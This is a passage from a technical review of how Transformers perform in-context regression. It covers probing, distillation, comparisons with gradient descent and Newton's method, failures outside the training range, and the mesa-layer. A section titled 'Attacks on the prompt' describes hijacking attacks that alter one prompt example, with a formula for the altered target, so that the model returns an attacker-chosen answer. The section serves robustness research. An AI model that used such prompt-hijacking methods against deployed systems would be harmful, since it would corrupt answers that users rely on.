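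A linear model $\Phi$ predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ for every possible state if $\Phi\, O_k = O_k W^*$. If each observation has $n_s$ components and the state has $n_h$, then $O_k$ has $k n_s$ rows and $n_h$ columns. When

$$k\, n_s \ge n_h ,$$

the stacked observations normally determine the hidden state, and $\Phi = O_k W^* O_k^{\dagger}$ solves the equation, where $O_k^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. With fewer observations, two different states can look the same and then develop differently, so in general no linear rule works. Once a network has bound enough observations, it can solve the task by ordinary regression from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$. It never needs to know $W^*$ or $C^*$, which the standard method for tracking hidden states, the Kalman filter, takes as given.

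With 5 observed and 15 hidden numbers, the condition requires at least three observations. In the trained networks, probes on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the elements at positions 46 to 49 with low error, which makes five with the current element. Noise could explain the extra two, because older observations help average out errors when the data are noisy, so there is no sharp cut-off. Networks with larger token vectors stored the earlier elements more clearly. The vectors ranged from 5 to 80 components, and a vector of 5 has room for only one observation.

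The change from binding one earlier element to binding several is better evidence than binding on the simple task, because the theory correctly predicted that a change in the data would lengthen the memory. But this prediction follows from the structure of the task, and any good method for predicting the next observation has to look back just as far.

In the nonlinear task, the state passes through a small neural network $f^*$ before $W^*$ acts on it, so the next element is a linear function of $f^*(s_t)$ but not of $s_t$. $W^*$ changes between sequences but $f^*$ doesn't, so training can store $f^*$ in the network's weights. In the trained Transformers, probes could recover $f^*$ of the current and preceding elements from early layers, and the probes on the early MLPs improved during training. The MLPs therefore seem to produce these features and attention then seems to pair them. These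 Transformers were not entirely standard, because they normalized queries and keys in a less common way.

### Probes for the intermediate results

An optimization algorithm would have to run in the later layers. Von Oswald and colleagues probed there for the next element $s_{t+1}$ and the preconditioned input $A^{-1}s_t$ of Proposition 2. They fitted a separate probe for every layer and every position in the sequence. Here $A$ is again the sum of $s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top$ over the earlier inputs plus a ridge penalty.

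The researchers probed the six-layer linear network, whose tokens already contained pairs, and then the seven-layer softmax Transformer. In both, the two probes became more accurate from layer to layer and as the context grew. The same happened on the partly observed task, with five stacked observations in place of $s_t$, and on the nonlinear task, with the true features in place of $s_t$.

The result for the next element is expected. The network computes its prediction from the last layer, so a probe there has to succeed if the network predicts well. If the network builds up its prediction gradually, probes will improve with depth, whatever method it uses. More context also makes the next element easier to predict for any learner.

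The preconditioned input is more informative, because it is not a target in the training loss. But even here, the improvement with context is hard to interpret. $A$ is a sum over the earlier elements, so it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the context, and $A^{-1}s_t$ shrinks. The squared error of a probe that always output zero would therefore also fall, unless one divides it by the size of the target. Comparing layers at a fixed position avoids this problem and gives better evidence.

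In a control experiment, all sequences shared one $W^*$. In a six-layer linear network trained on these sequences, the probe for the preconditioned input performed worse overall and barely improved with depth. The probe therefore does not succeed in every well-trained network, but it seems to succeed where the network has to infer $W^*$ from the context.

The two probes also suggest that the networks don't follow Proposition 2 exactly. If they did, the prediction would appear only in the last layer. Before that, each token would contain an estimate of $A^{-1}s_t$, and converting this to $s_{t+1}$ requires a matrix that differs between sequences, so a single linear probe can't do it. But the probe for the next element improved gradually across layers. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the linear network's algorithm as a hybrid that lowers the loss and improves the conditioning at the same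 time. That description would also fit GD++, the algorithm that training had produced in the regression models.

### Later softmax layers that act almost linearly

All the constructions for sequences use linear attention, so they can describe a standard Transformer only if its softmax layers behave nearly linearly. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by replacing the layers one at a time. They ran the trained Transformer on many sequences and recorded the inputs and outputs of a given softmax layer. They then trained a linear attention layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, a procedure called distillation. Finally, they replaced the softmax layer with the linear one and measured the Transformer's loss.

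They did this for observations with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 components, using sequences four times as long as the number of components. The replacement failed for the first layer at every size, which makes sense if that layer binds tokens, since attending to a single neighbour requires sharply peaked attention. From the second layer on, the replacements got better as the number of components increased, and with many components they hardly changed the loss.

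One likely reason is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so no single earlier token dominates the attention scores and the softmax stays in its nearly linear range. In a small model with two layers and one head, the distilled weights also looked much like the originals, which suggests that the linear layer produced the same outputs by a similar computation.

The experiment replaced only one layer at a time, so it doesn't prove that the network would still work with all its later layers replaced at once. The approximation was also worse in low dimensions, where the softmax may do something that the linear theory leaves out.

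### Retrieval and regression as the dimension grows

Nearly linear attention is hard to reconcile with induction heads, which need the opposite. For numerical data, an induction head's prediction is

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, s_{t'} \cdot s_t),$$

where the softmax runs over the earlier positions $t'$. With a large $\beta$, the formula simply copies the successor of the best match.

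A rough calculation shows why this fails in high dimensions. Suppose the earlier elements have equal length and point in random directions. The best match typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the current element when there are 40 earlier elements in 10 dimensions, but only about 0.35 when there are 240 in 60 dimensions. Multiplication by an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so the copied successor is as far from the true next element as the match is from the current one. If an element's squared length is 1, the squared error is about 0.7 in 10 dimensions and 1.3 in 60, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

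Least squares doesn't depend on a close match. Without noise, it needs only as many independent pairs as there are dimensions. In sequences four times as long as the dimension, it has enough pairs after about a quarter of the sequence, whether the dimension is 10 or 60.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two methods on their sequences, tuning $\beta$ separately for each dimension and also tuning the ridge penalty. The error of softmax retrieval rose with the dimension. The error of least squares was always lower and depended only weakly on the dimension.

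This comparison uses only the two algorithms, not a trained network. It explains why training would favour regression on such data, and the distillation experiment shows that the later layers don't need the sharp attention that retrieval depends on. Together they are good evidence against simple retrieval of raw elements in high dimensions. They are weaker evidence against retrieval in a learned feature space, which von Oswald and colleagues mention as one way around the problem. The data also favour regression by design, because a linear model with the right matrix correctly describes every sequence in the fully observed task.

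### Three layers, seven layers and the steps of Proposition 2

If each layer carries out one step of an algorithm, a deeper network's predictions should match those of the same algorithm run for more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers with three and seven layers and plotted their error at each position in the sequence. The curves almost coincided with those for three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The six-layer linear network likewise followed six steps.

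As in the comparison with GD++, the group tuned the algorithm's parameters, such as the step sizes of its Chebyshev iteration, to make the best predictions rather than to match the Transformers.

For the other two tasks, the group gave the algorithm the right features in advance: a suitable number of stacked observations for the partly observed task, and $f^*(s_t)$ for the nonlinear one. Seven steps of the algorithm again closely matched the seven-layer Transformers. In these tasks, the comparison tests whether the Transformer predicts as well as regression on ideal features. The evidence that it has found such features comes from the probes. A hybrid network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than all the others.

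The number of layers in the Transformer doesn't quite match the group's seven-step algorithm. The algorithm consists of six preconditioning steps and a final gradient step, which would take seven linear attention layers in their construction. The Transformer's first layer binds tokens, which leaves six. Each of those has four heads and an MLP, so it may well do more than one step's work, but then the layers correspond less closely to the steps than they appear to.

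The three-layer result is also more informative than the seven-layer one. After seven steps, any good iterative method is already close to the least-squares solution, whereas after three the remaining error is larger and depends more on the method.

### Few-shot regression without regression training

A network that runs regression on neighbouring tokens should be able to do so on data that were never meant as a sequence. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers on longer sequences, of 224 elements, and then gave them labelled examples:

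$$x_1,\; y_1,\; x_2,\; y_2,\; \dots, \qquad y_i = W^* x_i .$$

The inputs $x_i$ were independent random vectors, and $W^*$ was a new random orthogonal matrix. The networks had never received such prompts in training. After each $x_i$, the group compared the network's prediction with $y_i$. The error fell as the number of examples increased, so next-token training had produced a form of few-shot learning. The test was still close to the training data, since the matrices came from the same distribution.

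How the networks fell short is more informative than their success. Token binding joins every pair of adjacent tokens, so it produces both the correct pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and spurious pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, in which the "target" is unrelated to the "input". Von Oswald and colleagues fitted an ordinary least-squares model to both kinds of pairs, and its error curve resembled the Transformer's.

In both curves, the error rose over the first few examples before it started to fall. Other researchers have observed this early ascent in language models. Here, it happens because the spurious pairs act like noise, and when there are few pairs in total, a linear model can fit them all, including the spurious ones. As examples accumulate, the noise averages out.

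The damage doesn't disappear completely, though, as one can see from the least-squares formula for $N$ examples:

$$\Phi = \Big(\sum \text{target} \cdot \text{input}^\top\Big)\Big(\sum \text{input} \cdot \text{input}^\top\Big)^{-1} \approx (N W^*)\,(N I + N I)^{-1} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^* .$$

The spurious pairs add nothing to the first sum on average, but they double the second. The fitted model therefore predicts the correct vector scaled by one half, however long the prompt is. Its squared error is a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

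The group then tried prompt tuning, which improves a language model's performance on a task by training a few extra input vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. They trained a single vector as a separator to go after each example, so the prompt became $x_1, y_1, \text{separator}, x_2, y_2, \text{separator}$ and so on. This reduced the error considerably. Adding twenty more trained vectors at the start of the prompt improved the predictions for the first few examples.

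The separator removes much of the noise by keeping $y_i$ apart from the unrelated $x_{i+1}$, but this may not account for all of the gain. In an exact least-squares fit, each $y_i$ would still count as an input, now with the separator as its target, so the fitted model would still shrink towards half of $W^*$ for most queries. The trained vector may also change the network's computation in some other way.

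In the last test, the prompt contained examples from one matrix followed by examples from another, and the Transformer's error on the second task also fell with more examples.

The early ascent supports the idea that the networks fit a regression model to overlapping pairs. This shared mistake is better evidence than a shared success would be, because fewer methods would produce it. But the ordinary least-squares model has the same early ascent, so this result doesn't show whether the networks use gradient descent or compute the same fit another way.

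### What probes and loss curves leave open

A successful probe shows that some quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the quantity, and that later layers may not use the quantity at all.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, documented a clear case of the second kind. They trained ten-layer Transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with $D$ giving the position of the digit. The formula for the answer is

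$$\lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B ,$$

so $B^D$ and $N/B^D$ are natural intermediate results. The networks answered 99.83 per cent of new questions correctly. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96 per cent of the variance in $N/B^D$. It looked as if the networks were working through the formula.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the token for $D$ with the corresponding values from a different question. If the answer positions were reading $N/B^D$ there, using values from a question with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. So the quotient was present at that token, but the answer positions took only $D$ from it. The probes also did fairly well on untrained networks with random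 weights, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones.

The same could be true of the preconditioned input. A seven-layer Transformer computes many functions of the earlier elements, and a linear combination of them may approximate $A^{-1}s_t$ even if the network computes its prediction another way. The control with a fixed $W^*$ makes this less likely, at least for the linear network, but it doesn't test whether the later layers use the preconditioned input.

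Researchers have standard ways to test this. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes the activation directions that a probe relies on and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. A test of Proposition 2 could go further, because the construction predicts the size of the effect. Its last layer multiplies the estimate of $A^{-1}s_t$ by $\sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top$, so adding a vector $\delta$ to the estimate just before that layer should change the prediction by this matrix times $\delta$.

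Interventions can also mislead, since one may have no effect because the network stores the same information in many places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a study of in-context learning, a probe identified the task from the activations with 100 per cent accuracy, but replacing the activations at any single position never transferred the task to another prompt. The task transferred only when the experimenters replaced the activations at nearly all positions together.

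Of the experiments on the sequence models, only the distillation test changes a trained network's computation. It shows that the later layers can work without the softmax, but not which quantities they pass to one another. The loss curves are even weaker evidence about the network's internal computation, because different algorithms can reach the same loss.

One network can also use more than one mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer Transformer on a very similar task. They generated noise-free sequences from random $5 \times 5$ orthogonal matrices, cut them into segments and mixed the segments. A label before each segment indicated which sequence it came from. To predict the first element after a label, the network had to use the label to recall the right sequence. To predict the second, it could instead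 identify the sequence from the first element.

The network learned to predict the second element much earlier than the first. Tests on unusual prompts showed that its predictions for the second and later elements depended very little on the labels. Daniels and colleagues then used edge pruning, which removes connections inside the network to find the ones a prediction depends on, and found completely separate circuits for the first and second elements.

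## Behavioural tests: which algorithm fits the predictions

Behavioural tests ignore a network's internals and compare its predictions with those of known algorithms, on data where the algorithms disagree. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues tested Transformers trained on noiseless regression in eight dimensions. They compared the Transformers' predictions with those of nearest neighbours, one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of single-example gradient steps, ridge regression and least squares. They also fitted a linear model to each Transformer's predictions on many queries and compared its weights with those of each algorithm.

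The best network, with 16 layers, made predictions within a squared error of 0.01 of those of least squares for almost any number of examples. This held even for prompts with fewer than eight examples, where the network's predictions matched those of the smallest weights that fit the examples perfectly. On noisy data, the ridge penalty that best fit the network's predictions was always the optimal one, as expected of any well-trained network.

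Small networks can't reach the optimum, so their errors are more informative about which algorithm fits their predictions. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even though the data had no noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

However, the ridge phase is ambiguous, because ridge regression and a few steps of gradient descent both shrink the weights more in directions where $X^\top X$ has a small eigenvalue. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, ridge regression recovers a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the least-squares weight, and $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ recover $1-(1-\eta s)^k$. For eigenvalues of 1 and 4, a penalty of 1 gives 0.50 and 0.80, while three steps of size 0.2 give 0.49 and 0.99. The candidates included only one full gradient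 step, so a network that took three or four could have looked most like ridge regression.

### Newton's method and GD++

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared algorithms with a Transformer layer by layer. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, froze it, and fitted a new output layer at every depth to get predictions. For each layer, they then found how many steps of an algorithm produced errors along the prompt that best matched that layer's.

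Their main candidate was an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

Substituting the update gives $I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2$, so each iteration squares the remaining error. An error of 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03 over five iterations. Gradient descent that removes a tenth of the error per step needs 32 steps to reach the same error.

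From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the Transformer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the Transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. The last layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution. The test gave a different result for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, which predicted recent examples better than earlier ones, as an algorithm that takes one step per example would.

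Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on data with a condition number of 100. The Transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-conditioned data, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. The steep directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner like the one in Ahn and colleagues' theorem could have helped. But half the eigenvalues were always 100 and half were always 1, so training could have adapted the network to those two values.

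These results rule out plain gradient descent, at one step per layer, as an account of this model. They don't rule out GD++. According to a theorem in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, GD++ with suitable coefficients reaches a relative error of $\epsilon$ in a number of steps of order

$$\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon),$$

which is also the rate of Newton's method. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method and count this in favour of their own view. Nor do they insist on Newton's method in particular, since BFGS, another algorithm that uses curvature, showed the same trend. Much of the dispute is therefore about names, as it was with EAGLE.

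A Newton iteration roughly doubles the highest power of $S$ in the fitted model, so three iterations multiply it by about eight, whereas a GD++ layer triples it. By this measure, a Transformer layer that matches three Newton iterations does more than a GD++ layer can. But well-chosen coefficients can achieve more with the same powers of $S$, and each layer of this Transformer also had eight softmax heads and an MLP.

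### Solvers that reach the same answer

Matching a network to the nearest step of an algorithm works badly once the candidates have converged. Yan and colleagues had this problem with Gaussian kernel regression, the similarity-based method they had built a softmax network by hand to perform. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on random smooth functions of five inputs, with up to 40 examples. The predictions got closer to those of exact kernel ridge regression with depth, and longer prompts needed more layers. The match got worse in the later layers when they substituted a different kernel, and it disappeared when they replaced the trained network with a random one.

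Yan and colleagues then compared each layer with five iterative solvers: two kinds of Richardson iteration, conjugate gradients, gradient descent and accelerated gradient descent. In the late layers, all five fitted about equally well because they all converge to the same solution. The researchers therefore claim only that the network refines its answer toward kernel regression. On data noisier than in training, the network did better than exact kernel regression with the training penalty, but it did worse on cleaner data. This suggests a solver that stops early, since stopping early smooths the fit, which helps only when there is enough noise to remove. However, other sources of extra smoothing would have the same effect.

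Simple regression with one input shows the same ambiguity between an iterative method and a formula. Hagiwara's two-layer networks could use layer normalization to divide by the variance of the inputs, but only two of ten clearly did. His earlier paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), used a slightly different network. The correlation with the formula's divisor exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, but was only 0.51 in the most accurate run. Training evidently produces other solutions that work equally well.

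Four gradient steps nearly matched Hagiwara's best network, but only with the right step size. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the error 35-fold. A two-layer network would also have to fit two steps into each layer. Testing on more widely spread inputs would distinguish gradient descent with a fixed step size from an algorithm that divides by the variance. If the step size is ideal for inputs with variance 1, doubling their standard deviation raises the variance to 4, and each step then multiplies the remaining error by $1-4=-3$. After four steps the error would be 81 times its starting size, while a network that divides by the variance would still be exact.

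### Memorized tasks and general methods

All these candidates fit a new model to each prompt. A network trained on a limited set of tasks has another option, which is to store the tasks and work out which one the prompt comes from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested for this by drawing every training prompt from a fixed list of $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$. For such data the best possible predictor is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

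$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

This predictor gives the most weight to the vectors that best explain the examples. On a new task, it can only mix answers from the tasks it was trained on, whereas ridge regression works for any weight vector, so prompts with new tasks clearly separate the two methods.

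The main network had eight layers and saw up to 16 noisy examples in eight dimensions. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it.

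Above the threshold, the network does not minimize its training loss, since memorizing would have achieved a lower one. Its general method results partly from the limits of the network and the base optimizer. The other experiments by Raventós and colleagues fit this explanation. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider tokens raised it. A network with four layers switched to the general method at only about 2,900 tasks. Memorization may also explain why von Oswald's group found no gradient step in a layer trained on 128 repeated prompts, though they repeated whole prompts and not just weight vectors.

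*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the internal workings of networks on both sides of such a transition. The two-layer Transformers predicted sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The researchers removed connections one at a time to find which ones the predictions depended on. Networks trained on many chains used an induction circuit to count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Networks trained on few chains pooled information from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain had produced it, and later layers used that summary to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities.

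So the two methods ran on different circuits. There were also two thresholds. Below the lower one, the network memorized and never found the general method. Between them, it generalized for a while and then memorized. Above the upper one, it kept generalizing, apparently because it could no longer store all the chains. The upper threshold resembles the one in regression, where longer training also had opposite effects above and below it. But the general method here is counting, so a network can succeed on new tasks without optimizing anything.

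### Targets outside the training range

A numerical algorithm should also work on problems of a different size. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. They first made the Transformers deeper. At shallow depths the error fell faster than gradient descent's, as Fu and colleagues had found, but it then levelled off. Models with 32 and 64 layers differed little, and the best squared error was about $10^{-8}$, nearly a million times larger than the error gradient descent can reach with the same number format.

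The more damaging test used a 12-layer Transformer. Liu and colleagues drew the true weights from a wider distribution, which made the targets in the prompt ten times as large, and left the regression inputs unchanged. The network's squared error grew by a factor of $10^8$. The predictions of least squares and of gradient descent started from zero are linear in the targets, so multiplying every target by ten multiplies their predictions by ten and their squared error by only a hundred, apart from rounding.

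Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, measured the failure at several scales. They trained 12-layer Transformers on polynomials of a single input, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, and then widened only the coefficient range. The table below gives the mean squared errors for straight lines. Its third column divides the Transformer's error by the error from always predicting zero, which is $4c^2/9$ for coefficients between $-c$ and $c$.

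| Largest coefficient $c$ | Transformer | Relative to predicting zero | Polynomial kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.00021 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 0.0023 |

The error of kernel ridge regression rises by a factor of about 100 from the first row to the last, as it should for a method that is linear in the targets. The Transformer's error rises by a factor of three million. Ordinary least squares is exact in every row.

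Part of the reason is that a standard Transformer normalizes each token's vector just before the output layer, which limits how large a prediction can be. Naim and colleagues prove that this limit exists and show that predictions flatten out at fixed values as the targets grow. But when they trained a network without the final normalization, its error still rose steeply. They also report that dividing each prompt's labels by their own scale, then multiplying the prediction by that scale, did not fix the problem. This is puzzling for this shift, because after the division a prompt with coefficients ten times as large is identical to an ordinary one, so the relative error should not change.

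### Attacks on the prompt

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) changed a few examples instead of the whole distribution. In a hijacking attack, an adversary alters one or more examples in the prompt to force a chosen answer. If two systems run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other. They attacked a single linear attention layer and GPT-2-style Transformers, all trained on prompts of 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions.

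One altered example is enough to control the linear layer. After training, its prediction is $\frac{1}{61}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_\star)$, where 61 is $N+d+1$. To get the answer $y_{\text{bad}}$, the adversary can keep an example's input $x_{\text{adv}}$ and change its target to

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{61\, y_{\text{bad}} - T}{x_{\text{adv}}\cdot x_\star},$$

where $T$ is the sum over the other examples. Anwar and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind works at every stage of training. The adversary can also leave the target alone and change the input.

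Attacks designed for the linear layer failed against the GPT-2-style models, and attacks transferred poorly between those models and least squares. They also transferred poorly between large Transformers that differed only in random seed, although these models were equally accurate on ordinary prompts. They transferred readily between small Transformers. Anwar and colleagues conclude that large networks trained in the same way may learn different algorithms, and that outside the training distribution these algorithms differ from both gradient descent and least squares.

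The failed transfer from the linear layer is weaker evidence than it seems. That layer takes one gradient step, and nobody expects a 12-layer network to do only that. The attacks also need extreme values. To shift the linear layer's prediction by 4.5, the typical size of a target, the adversary must usually change a target by about 61. A GPT-2-style model that saturates on large targets would not shift its prediction in the same way, so this result may partly repeat the finding of Naim and colleagues. The differences between seeds are stronger evidence.

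Training on attacked prompts made the GPT-2-style models much more robust, even to attacks on more examples than were attacked in training. Least squares can't be trained to be robust in this way, because its prediction is linear in every target and a large enough outlier can always move it. The robust models must therefore use some other method.

### How much a fixed step size explains

Defenders of the gradient-descent account can reply that least squares is the wrong standard. An optimizer whose step sizes were set in training also fails outside the range it was trained on, as von Oswald's single linear layer did on wider inputs. Wider inputs increase the curvature. With the step size from the one-input example, doubling the inputs would multiply the error by $3^{12}$, about 530,000, over twelve steps. The gradient-descent account therefore predicts a sudden collapse on wider inputs.

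A fixed step size could explain some of the contrary evidence. The error again rose sharply when Naim and colleagues widened the inputs in a further experiment with ten-dimensional inputs, and fixed steps could have caused this. They could also explain why some attacks that alter an input failed to transfer. Against the linear layer, such an attack typically needs an input about three times the usual length. This input adds about 185 to the curvature $X^\top X$ in its own direction, whereas the largest eigenvalue for an ordinary prompt is around 117. Fixed steps that suit ordinary prompts may therefore diverge on a prompt containing this input, although least squares would still work.

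But the reply doesn't apply to the most striking results. Liu and colleagues' tenfold test and the tests behind the errors in the table changed only the targets. The curvature depends only on the inputs, so every step size that worked before still works. The same is true of GD++, which reconditions the data using only the inputs. The richer algorithm in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* has terms that grow with the square of the targets, so larger targets could disrupt it. But those terms are useful when the noise varies between prompts, and these networks were trained on data without noise.

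The levelling-off at $10^{-8}$ needs another explanation, which may have more to do with training than with the algorithm. Once the error is tiny, reducing it further barely lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues found that standard training stalled near $10^{-5}$ even for architectures that can express gradient descent almost exactly.

A more promising defence is that the network runs an optimizer whose arithmetic is accurate only within the training range. Gradient descent needs multiplication, and Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax head cannot multiply exactly for all inputs. In their experiments, eight-layer Transformers trained only to multiply numbers had an error of about $10^{-6}$, while two layers were enough to copy or add numbers to within $10^{-8}$. The hand-built softmax networks have the same weakness, since they rely on approximations that hold only for small or bounded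 values. Linear attention can multiply exactly, and when Liu and colleagues used a special high-precision procedure to train linear attention and a related architecture on individual gradient steps, both were nearly as accurate as the number format allows. But those networks, like Huang and colleagues' layer, were trained explicitly to reproduce the steps.

This defence could also explain the differences between random seeds, if each network's approximations fail differently outside the training range. But accepting it means dropping the claim that a standard Transformer has learned a general-purpose solver, and tests outside the range no longer support gradient descent. The evidence for gradient descent in softmax models must then come from prompts like those in training, where several algorithms often give nearly the same answers.

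## Building the solver into the architecture: the mesa-layer and its successors

If standard Transformers use several layers to approximate a least-squares fit, a single layer that computes the fit exactly should do at least as well. Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer partly to test this prediction. It keeps the keys, values and queries of ordinary attention but replaces the weighted sum of values with the solution of a ridge regression problem. Because the solver is built in, training only has to find a useful regression problem.

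If the new layer had done worse than the attention layers it replaced, that would have counted heavily against the hypothesis. Good results are weaker evidence in its favor, because a layer can suit a task without resembling what other networks do on that task.

### The regression inside the layer

At position $t$, each head has received keys $k_1, \dots, k_t$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_t$. The mesa-layer treats the keys as inputs and the values as targets, and fits a linear model to them:

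$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \Phi \rVert^2 .$$

The mesa-layer then applies the fitted model to the query and adds $P\,\hat\Phi_t\, q_t$ to the token. Each head learns its own penalty $\lambda$ during training, which the paper writes as $1/\lambda$. For the synthetic sequences, a natural choice is $s_{t-1}$ as the key and $s_t$ as both the value and the query, which makes $\hat\Phi_t q_t$ the ridge prediction of $s_{t+1}$.

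Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\Phi_t = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top \Big) R_t, \qquad R_t = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top + \lambda I \Big)^{-1} .$$

The sum in the first brackets is the matrix that linear attention builds. The new factor, $R_t$, corrects for overlap between the keys. When $\lambda$ is very large, the keys barely affect the inverse and $R_t$ is close to $I/\lambda$. The layer then computes linear attention divided by $\lambda$, and the projection $P$ can undo the division. Training can therefore reduce the layer to linear attention by raising $\lambda$.

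Inverting a matrix from scratch at every position would be slow. But each token adds only one product $k_t k_t^\top$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t}, \qquad R_0 = \frac{1}{\lambda} I .$$

This method is called recursive least squares. It changes the fitted model by

$$\hat\Phi_t = \hat\Phi_{t-1} + (v_t - \hat\Phi_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top R_t ,$$

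which is the delta rule with the matrix $R_t$ in place of the learning rate.

The example that exposed the bias of causal stacks also shows why the matrix helps. The inputs were $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the targets were 1 and 2, and the weights $(1,1)$ fit both. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weights after the first example are about $(0.99, 0)$. $R_1$ is now 0.99 in the first direction and still 100 in the second, because no input so far has had a second component. The second example therefore changes almost only the second weight, giving $(1.00, 0.99)$. The delta rule has one learning rate for all directions. If that rate is just large enough to fit the new example, the rule changes both weights equally and ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$, which no longer fits the first example.

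Ding and colleagues' infinitely deep causal stack also ended at $(1.5, 0.5)$ because the limit they derived is the delta rule with learning rate $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$. An infinite stack of their constructed linear attention layers therefore fits the data no better than one pass of the delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues had already built into a single layer called DeltaNet.

### One mesa-layer against many attention layers

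Von Oswald and colleagues first compared single layers on fully observed linear sequences, with tokens that already contained pairs of neighbouring elements. The mesa-layer had a much lower error than a linear attention layer. Six linear attention layers nearly matched one mesa-layer. The mesa-layer also did best on sequences that shrink over time.

Ordinary tokens contain only one element each, so the network has to bind them first. The group built a hybrid of one standard softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer, each with four heads. After training, the softmax layer attended to the current and previous tokens, as the first layer of the deep Transformers had. Networks with two mesa-layers and no softmax generally did worse, and their first layer bound tokens less clearly. This fits the earlier finding that token binding was hard to learn with linear attention alone.

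The two-layer hybrid had lower error than the seven-layer softmax Transformers on all three kinds of sequence: fully observed, partly observed and nonlinear. As the softmax Transformers got deeper, their error approached the hybrid's. The group counts this as further evidence that the Transformers approximate the same solution.

That inference is weaker than it looks because the tasks were designed to suit least squares. Any network that gets better at them will approach the hybrid's error, whatever its layers compute.

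The hybrid is more useful in the few-shot test, where it can serve as a positive control for the standard Transformers because it certainly contains a regression solver. The standard Transformers' errors had resembled those of a regression fitted to both correct and spurious pairs. The hybrid's error was also above the best possible for regression, and a trained separator and prefix again helped. So a binding layer followed by a real solver produces this pattern. The control doesn't show which solver a softmax network uses, if it uses one.

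### First trials on text

An appendix to the 2024 paper reports preliminary tests on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Every multi-layer model began with a softmax layer, and the later layers were all softmax, all linear attention or all mesa-layers. The group trained two-layer models without MLPs and four-layer models with them. In the models that combined softmax with another layer type, they also applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to the keys and queries, which helped the layers without softmax considerably.

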